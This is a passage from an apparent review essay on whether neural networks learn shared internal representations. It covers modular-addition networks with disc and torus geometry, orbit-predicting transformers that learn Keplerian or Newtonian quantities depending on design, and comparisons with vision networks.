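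Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind. They looked at groups of neurons just after the attention layer and found that in both networks the inputs form a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. A true clock would produce only the rim. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with normal attention and those with constant attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

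The learned shape did change when a network without attention received the two inputs side by side instead of added together. The same kind of neurons then arranged them as a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two numbers' positions separate, whereas the disc keeps only their sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, and suggest that networks always learn either one shared shape or a projection of it.

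That definition of universality is generous, because a projection can discard information and many different shapes are projections of the same torus. The new measurements weaken the claim that attention selects between unrelated algorithms, but they don't fully explain why the outputs of Zhong's two networks differed. The correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in the pizza network and much less in the clock network. These networks share circles and approximate remainders, but not always the same arrangement of inputs or pattern of confidence, so whether they converge depends on how much detail the description includes.

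### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained this by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would also get from predicting orbits to the force that explains them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ above 0.9999.

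They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already represented Newton's law should learn this easily, since the force follows directly from masses and positions, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to fit the predicted forces, they got a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems. One formula ignored distance and made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

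Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to five architectures on two simpler tasks. They trained each network to predict the next step from a list of steps along a line with five positions, or the next move from the earlier moves in the board game Othello. They then trained it further on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the current position or board, and checked whether it gave the same label to sequences that led to the same position or board, and different labels to sequences that didn't. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect.

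| Architecture | Line: same position, same label | Line: different positions told apart | Othello: same board, same label | Othello: different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer did worst on the line. The other four architectures read a sequence step by step and update a running summary, which suits tracking a position. In Othello, no architecture was clearly best. Yet almost all the steps the five models chose on the line were legal, as were about 90 per cent of their top choices in Othello. Architecture therefore affected what the models had learned more than how well they did the original task.

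The Othello networks made systematic errors, tending to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to write out the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The training only required legal next moves, so telling apart boards that allow the same moves was of little use. KataGo's faulty judgement of rings may have a similar cause.

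### Kepler or Newton, depending on the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the design choices behind the failure. Vafa's network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word rather than a number, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered a bin's true coordinate with an $r^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network can hardly compute a force from distances it represents this inaccurately.

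Using fewer bins helped. In tests on a simple wave, doubling the number of bins made the error in the network's map about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the training data cut it by slightly more than half. Feeding in the coordinates directly avoids this problem, but small errors then build up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. Networks trained this way predicted orbits better than networks with bins at every amount of training data.

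They still did not compute forces accurately until the researchers also limited how far back they could look. Newton's law needs only two positions. For short time steps $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would move on to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it inwards by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is its true next position to three decimals. A network that sees only these two positions has to work out the pull, or something equivalent. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

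Liu and colleagues probed for both:

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $r^2$ about 0.999 | $r^2$ about 0.9 |
| 100 | $r^2$ about 0.9 | $r^2$ about 0.998 |

They call the network with the short view Newtonian and the one with the long view Keplerian. A score of 0.9 is high by the standards of the AlphaZero probes, so both concepts can be decoded from both orbit networks, and the networks differ only in how precisely. Force and orbit are closely related in such a simple system, so a moderately good probe score may be easy to get. Decoding a quantity also doesn't show that either network uses it.

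Liu's Newtonian network has not passed Vafa's test of adapting to new tasks, and its problem was easier, with one planet and a fixed strength of gravity. Shortening the network's view also removed information from its input, so the experiment did not change the design alone. It still shows that networks trained on the same orbits can learn different internal quantities. The Keplerian network, which had the longer view, made better predictions, so good performance did not favour Newton's concepts over Kepler's.

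### Why vision and the small tasks can both be right

The vision networks look fairly alike across designs, while small design changes seem to affect how a network adds numbers or predicts orbits. These results differ partly because the studies compare different things. Mahner and colleagues compared which images networks treat as similar, whereas Zhong, Liu and their colleagues asked which quantities networks compute on the way to an answer. Two vision networks might both group animals together but compute that grouping differently. The clock and pizza networks give the same answers and place the numbers on similar circles, so a broad measure of similarity might rate them as very similar.

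The tasks also differ in how many solutions they allow. Several methods of modular addition are perfectly accurate. In both orbit studies, the simulated planets did not pull on one another, so an ellipse described every orbit as well as Newton's law did. A vision network that must recognise thousands of kinds of object has fewer possible solutions, as Huh and colleagues argue. The 25 vision networks trained on single tasks fit this explanation, since their average universality was 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the networks. But those trained to classify objects and scenes also scored below that median, so the training images probably account for some of the gap.

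Shared human data may also make the vision networks more alike, but it can't be enough by itself, because the networks in Zhong's experiments all learned the same sums and still differed. A test with orbits could separate these explanations without any human data. If the planets were heavy enough to disturb one another, no fixed ellipse would fit, and a network with a long view would benefit from representing forces. If networks with short and long views then represented the same forces, the earlier difference would be due to a task that allowed either representation. If they still differed, the design would affect what networks represent even when the task favors forces.
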